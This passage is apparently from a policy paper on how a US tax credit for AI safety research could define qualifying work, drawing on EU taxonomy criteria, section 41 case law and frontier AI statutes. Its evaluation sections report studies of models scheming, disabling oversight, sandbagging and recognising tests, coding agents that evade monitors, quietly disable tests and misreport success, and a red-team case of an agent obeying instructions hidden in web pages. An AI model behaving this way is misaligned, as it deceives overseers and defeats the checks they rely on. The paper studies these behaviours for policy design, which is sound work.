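| Minimum safeguards | The company restricts access to hazardous biological data, logs who uses it and maintains a public safety framework |
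| Technical screening criteria | The company records in advance which attacks it wants to stop, tests the safeguard on attacks its developers have not seen, and measures how often it blocks legitimate questions |
| Enabling activity | Work on tools or test data qualifies if it is dedicated to safeguards that meet these criteria |
| Transitional activity | A cruder safeguard qualifies only while no better one is practical |

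The first rule is the hardest to turn into a number. The Commission can limit a power station's emissions in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, but AI risk has no such unit. If Congress required a safeguard to stop 95 percent of attacks, companies would choose easy attacks to test, and a well-run project that stopped 90 percent of hard ones would earn no credit. The draft rule is therefore based on what the project aims to do, and the technical criteria require the company to test it honestly.

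Without the word "dedicated", the rule on enabling work could let a large part of a developer's budget qualify. Faster chips, for example, help safety researchers, but they also help everyone else at the company.

A transitional safeguard might block every question about certain viruses. That would frustrate vaccine researchers, but it may be the best protection available for a year or two. The rule should have an expiry date, because otherwise the company would keep the credit until it admitted that its own product was out of date.

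### Refusing credit for work that raises dangerous capabilities

The second test has no counterpart in section 41 or the OECD's manual, and a safety credit needs one. The full rule might read:

> A company may not claim the credit for a project that materially increases an artificial intelligence system's ability to help cause a listed harm, compared with the same system without the project. This rule does not apply to a system that the company builds only for safety testing, keeps secure and does not release.

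The comparison has to be with the same system because more capable models generally know more about dangerous biology, as Ren and colleagues found. If officials compared this year's model with last year's, a good safeguard could lose its credit because the newer model was more capable.

The exception is necessary because safety researchers sometimes have to make dangerous things. For example, they may train a copy of the model that never refuses, to find out what the biology safeguard must stop. The European Commission faced a similar problem with research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Its 2026 draft criteria, which would replace parts of Annex I, restrict harmful chemicals but keep the legal exemptions for research.

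Like the EU's test, the rule covers every listed harm, whichever one the project addresses. A biology safeguard would lose its credit if the training used to build it also made the model much better at cyberattacks.

In the example claim, the rule matters most for line B, the $30 million of preference training. If the training made the model materially better at guiding a novice through laboratory work, the company could lose $7.5 million. The company would reply that the same training taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. That defense is fair if users can reach the model only through the company's own service, and in that case officials should test the model there with its refusals in place. If the company publishes the model's weights, users can train the refusals away, so officials should test the model without them.

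### Who could measure the harm

An official could start by asking the model questions about hazardous biology before and after the project's changes and comparing the answers. This is quick, but a model that answers factual questions about a virus correctly may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. A controlled trial gives better evidence. If 10 of 50 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the original model, and 20 of another 50 complete it with the changed model, the project has probably made a material difference.

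Such a trial would be slow and could cost more than a small project's credit, so it makes sense only for large claims or where the questions have already revealed a problem.

The developer has the best access to the model, but it stands to gain the credit. Outside evaluation firms are more independent, though many rely on developers for access and fees. The UK's AI Security Institute works on biological weapons, but Congress can hardly make a US tax credit depend on a foreign agency. The obvious American candidate is the former AI Safety Institute, but it still lacked a permanent leader in November 2026.

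Congress could let developers run the question tests themselves and reserve trials for a government laboratory whose staff are cleared to see secret information about weapons. The tax authority would need only the trials' conclusions, not a detailed account of how a model helped novices, since such an account would itself be dangerous.

### The taxonomy's own criteria for research

Annex I also has criteria for climate research, but they are narrower than the criteria for a safety credit should be. They use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in actual use). Research "close to market" qualifies only from level 6, which requires a demonstration of the technology in a realistic environment.

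The research must also help an activity meet the criteria that the annex sets for it. It must aim at a product that is not yet on the market and should cause lower emissions over its life than the best one on sale. At levels 6 and 7, the company may estimate the emissions itself, but it needs a patent no more than ten years old or a permit for a demonstration site. From level 8, an independent party must verify a full calculation.

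The biology safeguard would not qualify at first, because nobody has demonstrated it yet. The company would receive the credit only after solving most of the hard problems, and the $6 million of basic interpretability research in line A would never qualify. The Commission makes an exception for research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, which can qualify from level 1 if it could reduce emissions overall. A safety credit should follow that exception and require the written plan instead of the patent or permit.

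The March 2026 draft would keep level 6 for other research but widen its permitted aims. Research could qualify by improving the reliability, cost-effectiveness or "market penetration" of an activity that already met its green criteria. Similar wording in a safety credit would cover work to increase sales of a chatbot that already had good safeguards.

The draft also marks all the separate harm checks for this research "N/A", although the research must still not prevent the activity it serves from meeting that activity's own harm rules. This exemption sensibly spares engineers who design heat pumps some unnecessary work. But AI safety research can be dangerous before there is any product, so a drafter should not copy the exemption.

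### Gas and nuclear power

The taxonomy's most bitter dispute was over whether to include nuclear and gas-fired power. In 2022 the Commission added some of each, under pressure from countries including France, Poland and Romania, according to Enerdata's *EU Court upholds nuclear and gas green label, rejects Austria’s challenge*. Among the conditions, EUbusiness reports, is that a country with nuclear plants must already have a working disposal site for low-level waste and a detailed plan to open one for high-level waste by 2050.

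The General Court of the European Union rejected Austria's challenge on September 10, 2025, as summarized in its *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025). The judges accepted that nuclear power has almost no greenhouse gas emissions and that low-carbon alternatives could not yet meet demand continuously and at sufficient scale. They approved of reducing emissions gradually while allowing for security of supply. They considered Austria's arguments about droughts and climate hazards at nuclear plants too speculative.

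EREF's *EU Court ruling on Taxonomy sets dangerous precedent for sustainable finance* (2025), a press release from a renewable energy federation, objects that the ruling gives the Commission too much leeway and damages democratic oversight. The court's reasoning is defensible, since judges are poorly placed to compare energy technologies. But EREF has a point, because whether gas counts as green is a political question, and the delegated act let the Commission decide it through technical criteria.

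AI developers would make similar arguments to the Treasury. One might call training a larger model a transitional safety activity because a foreign rival would otherwise build one first. Congress should exclude the cost of training new models for release by statute. It should also give the Treasury express power to set technical thresholds, so that a court is less likely to strike them down.

The court also held that the Commission did not have to consider sabotage, or the risk that someone would misuse civilian nuclear technology for weapons. The danger a biology safeguard addresses is misuse, so the draft no-harm rule refers to a system's ability to "help cause" harm, which covers what other people do with it.

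### The cost of proving compliance

By October 2024, 2,180 firms outside finance had reported how much of their activity met the EU taxonomy's criteria, according to the memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2025). They reported €250 billion of qualifying capital spending in the second year, 34 percent more than in the first. The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at €1.2 trillion. Companies can therefore apply detailed criteria, but these figures don't measure how much of the investment would have happened anyway.

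Companies often said they reported so little mainly because it was hard to prove that they met the criteria. An activity that fails a single harm criterion loses its green status entirely. Rules on chemicals caused particular trouble for makers of solar panels, batteries and heat pumps, products the taxonomy exists to support.

The Commission began to simplify in July 2025:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
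| Shorter forms (2025) | A company with one green activity reports 28 data points instead of 78, a cut of 64 percent; banks report 89 percent fewer |
| Threshold for small activities (2025) | Companies need not assess activities that together make up less than 10 percent of the relevant total |
| Fewer companies (February 2026) | Only those with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million of turnover must report |
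| Revised criteria (November 2026) | Simpler tests across all six objectives; the Commission removes some criteria for making medicines |

Shorter forms save companies less work than one would expect from the percentages. Grant Thornton's *The European Commission adopts a new Delegated Act to simplify EU Taxonomy* points out that companies still have to assess their activities, which is most of the work.

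The 10 percent threshold would not transfer well to a tax credit. Under the taxonomy, a company that does not assess a small activity cannot call it green. If the safety credit accepted 10 percent of a claim without assessment, the company in the example would get $5 million for $20 million of unassessed spending.

The rule that one failure disqualifies everything would also be too harsh on companies with incomplete paperwork. If line A had to meet ten criteria and the company could document only nine, it would lose $5 million over one missing record. A statute could give companies 90 days to supply missing documents and reserve outright refusal for projects that break the no-harm rule.

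### How often the criteria would need revision

The Commission adopted its first climate criteria in June 2021 and has amended them four times since. *Technical Advice on selected KPIs under the Taxonomy Disclosures Delegated Act* (2026), from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, also lists four official notices on interpreting the reporting rules and recommends further simplification.

Some revisions correct criteria that required work for no benefit. The March 2026 draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2026), would drop an emissions calculation for geothermal energy because scientists have shown that its emissions are far below the limit. Other revisions update the criteria to reflect new laws and technology, which is why the Regulation requires the Commission to review them regularly.

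Writing detailed criteria takes time. The Commission asked for evidence in November 2025, received 431 submissions and held eleven meetings with industry. Many participants could describe their difficulties but struggled to turn them into precise proposals. The Commission adopted the new criteria on November 26, 2026. Business Quarter's *European Commission simplifies sustainable investment criteria* (2026) reports that they should apply from January 2028, more than two years after the call for evidence.

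A biology safeguard may change more in two years than a solar panel does, because attackers find new ways around it and the next generation of models may need a different design. If the Treasury took as long as the Commission did, a company might have to test its safeguard against attacks that no longer worked on any current model, while newer attacks went untested.

Detailed criteria still make the credit more predictable. A company deciding whether to spend $8 million on a biology safeguard could know beforehand that it would get $2 million back. Under a broad list, it might not find out until an audit several years later, so a cautious company would treat the credit as worth less.

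The best compromise is to write detailed criteria only where researchers largely agree on what to test. Biology safeguards are a reasonable candidate, but interpretability is not. It should stay under the simpler test of a listed subject plus a written plan. Congress would put the list of harms and the no-harm rule in the statute, and the Treasury would review the technical criteria every year. For up to three years, a project could keep using the criteria in force when it began, so a revision would not take away a credit the company had counted on. The latest version of the no-harm rule should apply from the start of each tax year, because a company should not keep earning credit for work that officials now know to be dangerous.

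## When evaluations and red-teaming count as research

A company that builds a biology safeguard has to test it. Line C of the example claim includes $25 million for evaluations and red-teaming, which is more than the claim includes for interpretability. Suppose $15 million of the testing money paid for developing new tests and $10 million for repeating established ones on each new model. Section 41 excludes "routine or ordinary testing" for quality control, so whether the repeated tests qualify for $2.5 million of credit depends on how a drafter adapts those words.

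### Quality control and design testing

The exclusion makes most sense in a factory. A maker of child car seats is doing quality control when it checks the bolts on one in every thousand seats it produces, but it is still working out the design when it crash-tests prototypes to find out whether they protect a child.

The Treasury's regulation under section 174, the older provision on research spending, makes the same distinction. It excludes quality-control testing, defined as checking whether particular units conform to specified parameters, but does not exclude tests of whether the product's design is appropriate.

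This exception could leave the exclusion with no effect for AI. Every copy of a model is identical, so a developer has no defects in individual copies to look for. It could therefore argue that any test of a new model is a test of the design, and that all $25 million counts.

The argument is reasonable but incomplete. The exception only stops section 174 from excluding the cost, and the work must still be part of a process of experimentation. Section 41 has its own exclusion for routine testing, and the eCFR text of the regulation on that exclusion does not repeat the exception. One of the regulation's examples of routine testing is a manufacturer testing whether newly bought paint nozzles work as the supplier specified. A misuse test with a fixed pass mark, such as fewer than one harmful answer in a hundred, seems similar.

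Calling the work "evaluation research" would not make it qualify, because the IRS tells its examiners that a taxpayer's labels do not determine the result. A safety credit should state its own rule on testing instead of relying on a regulation written for section 174, because Congress moved domestic research into section 174A in 2025.

### Where an evaluation involves uncertainty

Suppose the company wants a new test for deception. It will give an AI agent a programming job that cannot be finished and check whether the agent admits this in its report.

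| Step | What the company does | Is there uncertainty of the kind tax law requires? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to measure | Defines a deceptive report | Yes, if researchers try out rival measures; no, if managers simply choose one |
| Building tasks | Writes impossible jobs that look real | Yes, if models might recognize them as tests |
| Drawing out the model's full ability | Tries different instructions and tools | Yes |
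| Running the test | Gives the agent 1,000 jobs | Very little |
| Analyzing the results | Works out what the score means | Often |
| Repeating the test on each release | Runs the same jobs again | No, unless the test has stopped working |

The uncertainty has to concern capability, method or design. Not knowing the score in advance is not enough, just as a nurse who knows how to use a thermometer is not doing research by taking a patient's temperature.

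The first step is difficult because similar questions need different tests. The evaluation firm Apollo Research showed that frontier models can scheme, for instance by disabling oversight, when given a goal and then an obstacle to it. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a follow-up that tested, without heavy-handed prompting, whether models behave differently when they believe they are in use. The researchers gave each agent a memo saying whether it was being evaluated or in production, then let it act for up to 20 turns. Work to find out whether such a memo creates the right belief can qualify, because that is a question about method.

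Building realistic tasks is getting harder. Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations, and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. Their findings appear in *Notes*, a series of informal updates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If an agent recognizes the impossible job as a trap, its honest report is poor evidence of what it would tell a customer.

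The third step probably has the clearest claim to be research. A model may score low because it lacks an ability, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it is deliberately underperforming. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) mentions an experiment in which one change to the scaffolding, the software through which a model acts, raised the rate of scheming from 0 to 59 percent. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely but found many cases of cheating.

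Even an evaluation that finds no problem can be hard to interpret. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested three Anthropic models and found no misaligned sabotage of research. It warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, behaviour its method might not catch.

### METR's trouble with longer tasks

METR's best-known measurement shows how a routine test can become a research problem again. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

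Models soon became too capable for these tests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95 percent confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). The test was nearly saturated, meaning the model could do almost everything in it. Repeating it would have been easy but of little use.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the original plot, time horizons doubled every four months. At that rate, they would be eight times as long a year later, and the new tasks would need replacing too.

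The full title of METR's report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that important work often has no answer a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. This is good evidence that designing an evaluation takes judgment, but a task can require judgment without being uncertain in the tax sense.

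The analysis is also unsettled. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more robust than any single model's score.

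A company doing this kind of statistical work should claim it as part of developing the test. If the company claimed it separately, an examiner might object that statistics alone is not one of the sciences that section 41 accepts.

An expensive evaluation does not necessarily involve uncertainty. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. Timing people is not an experiment if the company already knows how to do it. But the company could count the cost under the 80 percent rule if at least four fifths of the work on the new test was experimental and the timing was more than routine data collection.

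### Routine work beside an experiment

Evaluation teams often mix the two kinds of work, running the standard tests before a release and trying something new at the same time. The leading US case on this mixture is the U.S. Tax Court's *Union Carbide Corp., et al. v. Comm* (2009). Union Carbide, a chemical company, claimed additional credits for 106 projects at its plants, and the court tried five of the largest.

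Three of the five are close to situations in AI testing.

In the first, the company treated a furnace with another firm's chemical to reduce coke, a deposit that damages equipment. The IRS called this routine data collection because the plant measured many of the same things every day. The court disagreed and the project qualified, because staff took extra measurements, took others more often than usual and analyzed the results. When the first treatment failed, they also changed the procedure and tried again.

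In another project, the company added a chemical to remove a contaminant from one of its products. Staff collected samples, but the company could not show that it had analyzed them beyond confirming that the contaminant fell below the limit. It had not experimented with doses either. The court held that the company was "merely validating" the change and allowed none of the claim for the project.

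The company also tested an additive that its supplier had already studied and recommended for the plant. Wanting to confirm the supplier's findings did not make them uncertain, because a taxpayer may not "turn its back on the available information". The same reasoning would apply to a developer that buys a proven misuse test and runs it as instructed.

Even when a project qualified as research, its costs had to qualify separately. Union Carbide wanted to count all the raw materials its plants used during the experiments, although it would have bought them anyway and it sold the resulting products. It claimed additional spending of $56 million for 1994 and $145 million for 1995 across all 106 projects. For the five projects on trial, the court allowed $1,045, the wages of two employees for 50 hours of work on the furnace test. The result is less harsh than it sounds because the company had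 already received credit for its research scientists.

The company appealed and lost. The Second Circuit held in *Union Carbide Corp. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner* (2012) that giving a tax credit for supplies a company would have used regardless "simply creates an unintended windfall". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013, according to KBKG's *Union Carbide Corporation R&D Tax Credit Case Now Final*.

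Suppose our company spends $2 million of staff time on its standard misuse test before a release. Its researchers spend another $300,000 finding out whether the model answers differently when the questions look less like a test. Under the reasoning in *Union Carbide*, only the $300,000 can count.

A drafter who wants that result should write it into the statute. The appeals court relied partly on deference to the IRS's reading of an ambiguous regulation, and judges now defer less. Judge Pooler also thought Congress might well have meant to credit the disputed supplies but had failed to write the law precisely enough.

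### The comparison with clinical trials

The OECD's Frascati Manual excludes routine tests even when research staff carry them out, but it has broader rules for clinical trials. Drug companies usually test a new medicine in three phases before approval: first for safety in a small group, then for signs that it works and at what dose, and finally in a large comparison with other treatments or a placebo. A fourth phase follows patients after the medicine goes on sale. By convention, the OECD counts the first three phases as research, and the fourth only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance.

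A phase 3 trial may use a method that statisticians have understood for decades, but it counts as research because the medicine is new. By analogy, a standard misuse test would count whenever the model was new, which complicates the case for excluding repeated AI tests.

The analogy with drug trials holds for some evaluations. A controlled trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work needs a design suited to that model, takes months and could change the company's plans. But most repeated tests are automated and take days. Developers also release minor updates far more often than drug companies finish new medicines. If the credit treated each update like a new medicine, a company could earn more credit by releasing more versions.

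The OECD's treatment of phase 4 clinical trials applies better to AI. Under the same approach, a company that monitors a released model would get credit for discovering something new about it, but not for counting known problems.

### Four cases

| Work | Section 41 as it stands | Under the OECD's manual |
|---|---|---|
| New test for deception | Qualifies if researchers compare alternatives | Qualifies |
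| Standard misuse test, repeated before release | Probably does not qualify | Does not qualify as a routine test, though the clinical-trial convention points the other way |
| Open-ended red-team exercise | Depends on how the testers work | Depends on whether it is systematic |
| Monitoring after release | Generally does not qualify | Qualifies only if it leads to an advance |

Engineers developing the biology safeguard may run the standard misuse test dozens of times to compare versions. These runs are part of the experiment, like the repeated testing of alternative designs in the regulation's example of the carmaker's hood, so the company should claim them under the safeguard project. A final run to confirm that the finished model meets the pass mark is not part of the experiment, because the engineers are no longer comparing designs.

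Red-teaming is harder to classify because a good exercise may have no script. The US regulation accepts trial and error if it is systematic. Suppose testers trying to make an agent reveal a customer's data suspect that it follows instructions hidden in web pages. They test that idea, find out which instructions work and try several fixes. This work is an experiment, even though they could not have predicted the results. Pasting in 500 known attack prompts and counting the successes would instead be a standard test done by hand.

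The written plan that the statute requires should therefore state the uncertainty, such as whether web pages can make the agent leak data, without specifying the attacks in advance. Testers can log their ideas as they go.

Two exclusions in section 41 affect monitoring, one for routine data collection and one for research after commercial production begins. They suit a team that counts how many users ask about explosives each week, but they suit new investigations less well. For example, Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. It found severe cases of agents evading monitors in around 2 percent of sessions and of agents misrepresenting their success in a similar share. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

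A developer that ran the same study on its own released model would learn something that tests before release could easily miss. It could claim the credit under the exception suggested earlier for behavior unknown at release. If it then produced the same figures every month, those reports would be routine.

### Would the exclusion discourage useful tests?

A familiar test may protect the public more than a new one. If next year's model can help someone make a biological weapon, the standard misuse test might reveal it, while a new test for deception would not. Under a narrow rule that credits only new tests, a company would pay 75 cents for each dollar of testing on the new test and the full dollar on the standard one. With a fixed testing budget, it might be tempted to rerun the standard test less thoroughly.

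Large developers have other reasons to run their standard tests. They do not want to release a model that causes a disaster, and some have promised to test for particular dangers. (Whether the credit should cover tests that a law requires is a separate question.) For large developers, a credit on repeated tests would mostly be the windfall that the appeals court described. The objection is stronger for a small developer that can barely afford to test.

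Congress can address the temptation to skip established tests by granting the credit only if the company ran them before releasing the model. A company that skipped its misuse test could not claim the credit for a new deception test on the same model. This condition would cost the Treasury nothing. If Congress also wants to pay for routine tests, it should do so openly at a lower rate. A 10 percent credit on the $10 million of repeated tests would be worth $1 million.

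### A rule based on new and changed methods

The narrow rule might read:

Testing an AI system counts as research only while the company is developing a test method, using it for the first time, or making a material change to it. A change is material if, before making it, the company recorded evidence that the existing method was no longer reliable.

This would let METR's situation qualify. A company could qualify by showing that its best model now completed nearly every task, or that models had begun to recognize the test. It could not do so by rewording the questions before each release, or by replacing questions that had leaked into training data with others of the same kind. An inspector who doubted the change could ask the company to run the old and new versions on the same model and compare the results.

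The size of a change to an evaluation is a poor guide to whether the work counts as research. A single change to the software around the model raised the rate of scheming from 0 to 59 percent, while a company could write 10,000 new questions without learning anything more about its method.

"First uses" also needs a numerical limit, since one run rarely shows that a test is reliable. Staff at one Union Carbide plant followed a "rule of three", and an expert witness testified that one or two trouble-free runs were not enough to dispense with researchers. A statute could similarly let a company claim for a new method on the first three models it tests. Three is somewhat arbitrary, but an inspector can easily check it. The company should not be able to claim for a method it bought ready-made unless it recorded a good reason to doubt that the method would work on its own models.

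The broad rule would be simpler:

> Testing an artificial intelligence system for a listed harm is research, whether or not the method is new.

| Spending in line C | Amount | Credit under the narrow rule | Credit under the broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and first using new tests, including exploratory red-teaming | $15 million | $3.75 million | $3.75 million |
| Repeating established tests and routine monitoring | $10 million | $0 | $2.5 million |
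| Total | $25 million | $3.75 million | $6.25 million |

Under the broad rule, the company would not have to divide its testers' time, and officials would avoid some arguments over what is new. But the rule would turn a research credit into a subsidy for ordinary operations, and the credit's cost would rise with every release. The narrow rule is the better choice if Congress adds the condition about established tests. The company would need time records that separate new work from repeated work, or it could lose the $3.75 million as well.

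## Whether to credit work the law already requires

Some of the $15 million that the company in the example spent on new tests may have been compulsory. Suppose $8 million went to a hidden-ability test, which checks whether a model is deliberately underperforming to hide a dangerous skill. European law required such a test, but a simpler version costing $6 million would have been enough. The other $7 million went to tests that no law requires. The credit on the compulsory $6 million is $1.5 million.

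### What frontier developers must do in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to harm public safety or society on a large scale. These providers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, deal with serious incidents and keep it secure, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024). The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission began enforcing them on August 2, 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for certain "high-risk" systems.

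California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most duties in both laws apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first to require a yearly independent audit.

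| Duty | Where it applies | Research or documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks | EU | Research, if the company has to develop a method |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU | Can include research |
| Keep models adequately secure | EU | Mostly purchases and operations |
| Write and publish a safety framework | California, New York | Documents |
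| Follow that framework | California, New York | Depends on what the company promised |
| Publish a report with each new model | California, New York | Documents |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | California, New York | Documents |
| Report serious incidents | EU; California within 15 days; New York within 72 hours | Documents |
| Pay for an independent compliance audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Neither; the auditor checks compliance |

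Several federal bills to regulate frontier developers were pending in Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law.

Most of these duties produce documents, which earn no credit anyway, and software for compiling them may be excluded as internal-use software. The drafter's decision therefore matters mainly for tests and safeguards.

The state laws require less testing than the EU's AI Act. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Act's *Article 55*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

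### Paying for what would happen anyway

The case against crediting compulsory work is that the company would do it without the credit. If the company was always going to spend the $6 million, the Treasury pays $1.5 million and gets no additional research.

The same reasoning applies to any spending that is only partly additional. At a 25 percent rate, the cost to the Treasury of each additional dollar of research is

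cost = 0.25 ÷ (1 − share that would have happened anyway)

With a 25 percent credit, each additional dollar of research spending costs the government 50 cents if half the spending would have happened anyway, and $2.50 if 90 percent would have. The cost for work the law already requires should be near the higher figure, provided the penalties are large enough to make companies comply.

In Europe, the penalties are probably large enough to make companies do the required work without a credit. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. A company with $10 billion of turnover could face a $300 million fine for skipping a $6 million test. A $1.5 million credit would add very little to its incentive to run the test.

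The American penalties are much smaller. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) caps a large developer's penalty at $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that cared only about money might skip $6 million of promised testing and risk the fine, so a credit could change its decision. But most large developers have a reputation to protect, and paying companies to obey the law would be an odd way to fix a weak penalty.

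A credit that excludes compulsory work may still subsidize work that companies would have done anyway. California's legislators found that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the law required it. Some of the $7 million of voluntary tests would probably have happened without a credit too.

### Reasons to credit it anyway

A company can comply well or badly. The EU's voluntary code of practice helps developers show they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the code as requiring testers to draw out a model's full abilities and to minimize the chance that the model deceives them. A company could do this with a few standard prompts, or spend months giving the model better tools and extra training. The public benefits from the more thorough version, which is a good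 reason to credit the $2 million the company spent beyond the minimum on its hidden-ability test, but not the first $6 million.

Small developers have a better claim than large ones to help with the minimum the law requires. A $6 million test costs 0.06 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $60 million. California and New York mostly avoid this problem by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from their framework duties. The EU's duties depend on the model, so a small company with a very capable model can face them.

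More small companies may soon be in that position. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the state laws' computing threshold today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Finally, excluding compulsory work gives companies a reason to oppose new safety laws. The company in the example gets $1.75 million of credit for its $7 million of voluntary tests. If Congress made those tests compulsory, the company would do the same work and lose $1.75 million a year. That is a small sum for a large developer, which would have bigger reasons to support or oppose such a law. Congress could still reduce this incentive by letting companies keep the credit for a year or two after a new requirement takes effect.

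### Diesel, rare diseases and state aid

Congress has paid companies to comply with a regulation before. In 2004 it added section 45H, *Credit for production of low sulfur diesel fuel*, to the Internal Revenue Code to help small refiners meet the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) new limits on sulfur in diesel. A refiner got 5 cents for each gallon of diesel it produced with at most 15 parts per million of sulfur, up to a total of 25 percent of what it had spent "for compliance" with the EPA's rules at the refinery that made the fuel. A refiner that spent $40 million could therefore get up to $10 million, which it would earn by producing 200 million gallons.

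A companion provision, the Internal Revenue Code's *Deduction for capital costs*, let the same refiners deduct 75 percent of those costs.

Section 45H is close to a pure subsidy for compulsory work. It covered costs from January 2003, almost two years before Congress passed it, and a credit cannot influence money already spent. It makes more sense as relief for small companies that had to make a large investment. Only refiners with at most 1,500 refinery workers and 205,000 barrels of average daily output qualified, and the 25 percent limit shrank for those above 155,000 barrels, falling to 12.5 percent at 180,000. Costs counted only until one year after the refiner's compliance deadline or the end of 2009, whichever came first.

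A drafter could copy those limits for small AI developers, but section 45H offers little support for crediting tests that the law already requires of a company that can afford a $200 million safety program.

The orphan drug credit, the model for Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal, also pays for tests that a regulator requires. However, a company must run those tests only if it chooses to develop a drug for a rare disease, which it might not do without the credit. Frontier developers, by contrast, hardly need a subsidy to build the models they have to test.

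EU state-aid rules, which restrict the subsidies governments may give to companies, generally take the opposite approach to section 45H. A government may help a factory go beyond a mandatory environmental standard, but it generally may not pay the factory just to meet the standard. Suppose a filter that meets the legal limit costs €4 million and a much cleaner one costs €7 million. Only the extra €3 million can justify aid. The rules have made exceptions for companies that meet a new standard well before it takes effect. The Commission revises these rules, so a drafter borrowing the wording would need to work from the current text.

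### When the law enforces a company's own promises

California and New York require a large developer to follow the framework it wrote, and both can fine it for failing to. This makes "required by law" hard to define, because each company partly decides what the law requires of it.

Suppose two developers each spend $6 million on the same new test for deception. The first promised the test in its framework, and the second wrote only that it would "consider appropriate evaluations". If the credit excludes everything the law requires, the second developer gets $1.5 million, while the first, which was more cautious, gets nothing because it made a clear promise.

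The first company could also rewrite its framework. SB 53 would require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. That may be embarrassing, but it is a small burden compared with $1.5 million a year.

Frameworks can cover a lot of research. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers that follow the EU's code, has sections on building suitable evaluations, giving evaluation teams adequate resources and checking whether safeguards work. A company that adopted all these sections in detail could lose most of its credit for line C.

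The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would make the conflict worse. A company would have to publish a safety framework to get the credit. State law would oblige a large developer to follow that framework, so the exclusion would deny credit for the work the framework described.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends laws of this kind on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If that is right, lawmakers should want companies to make specific promises. The safety credit should therefore not exclude work that is required only by a company's own framework. This will pay for some work that companies had already promised to do, but excluding that work would reward companies for keeping their promises vague.

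### Finding the legal minimum

The EU's duties are harder to deal with because some are very broad. Almost any safety project, including the deception monitor and the biology safeguard, helps to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. An official could also argue that the duty to keep models secure requires the $5 million transfer limiter in line D. A strict exclusion could remove most of the research the credit is meant to encourage. The exclusion should apply only where a law names a particular kind of test or safeguard, or where a regulator has ordered one. The limiter still qualifies under that rule.

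The required standard for tests also rises over time. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that companies will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". If the company publishes a better hidden-ability test in March, regulators may expect every developer to use something similar by December. Officials should therefore apply the standard that was in force when a project began. Otherwise a company could lose credit for a test because it worked well enough that regulators later required it.

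A fixed date also means that companies would not have to recalculate old claims if a court later invalidated a law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the federal government could challenge the New York and California laws under an executive order from President Trump.

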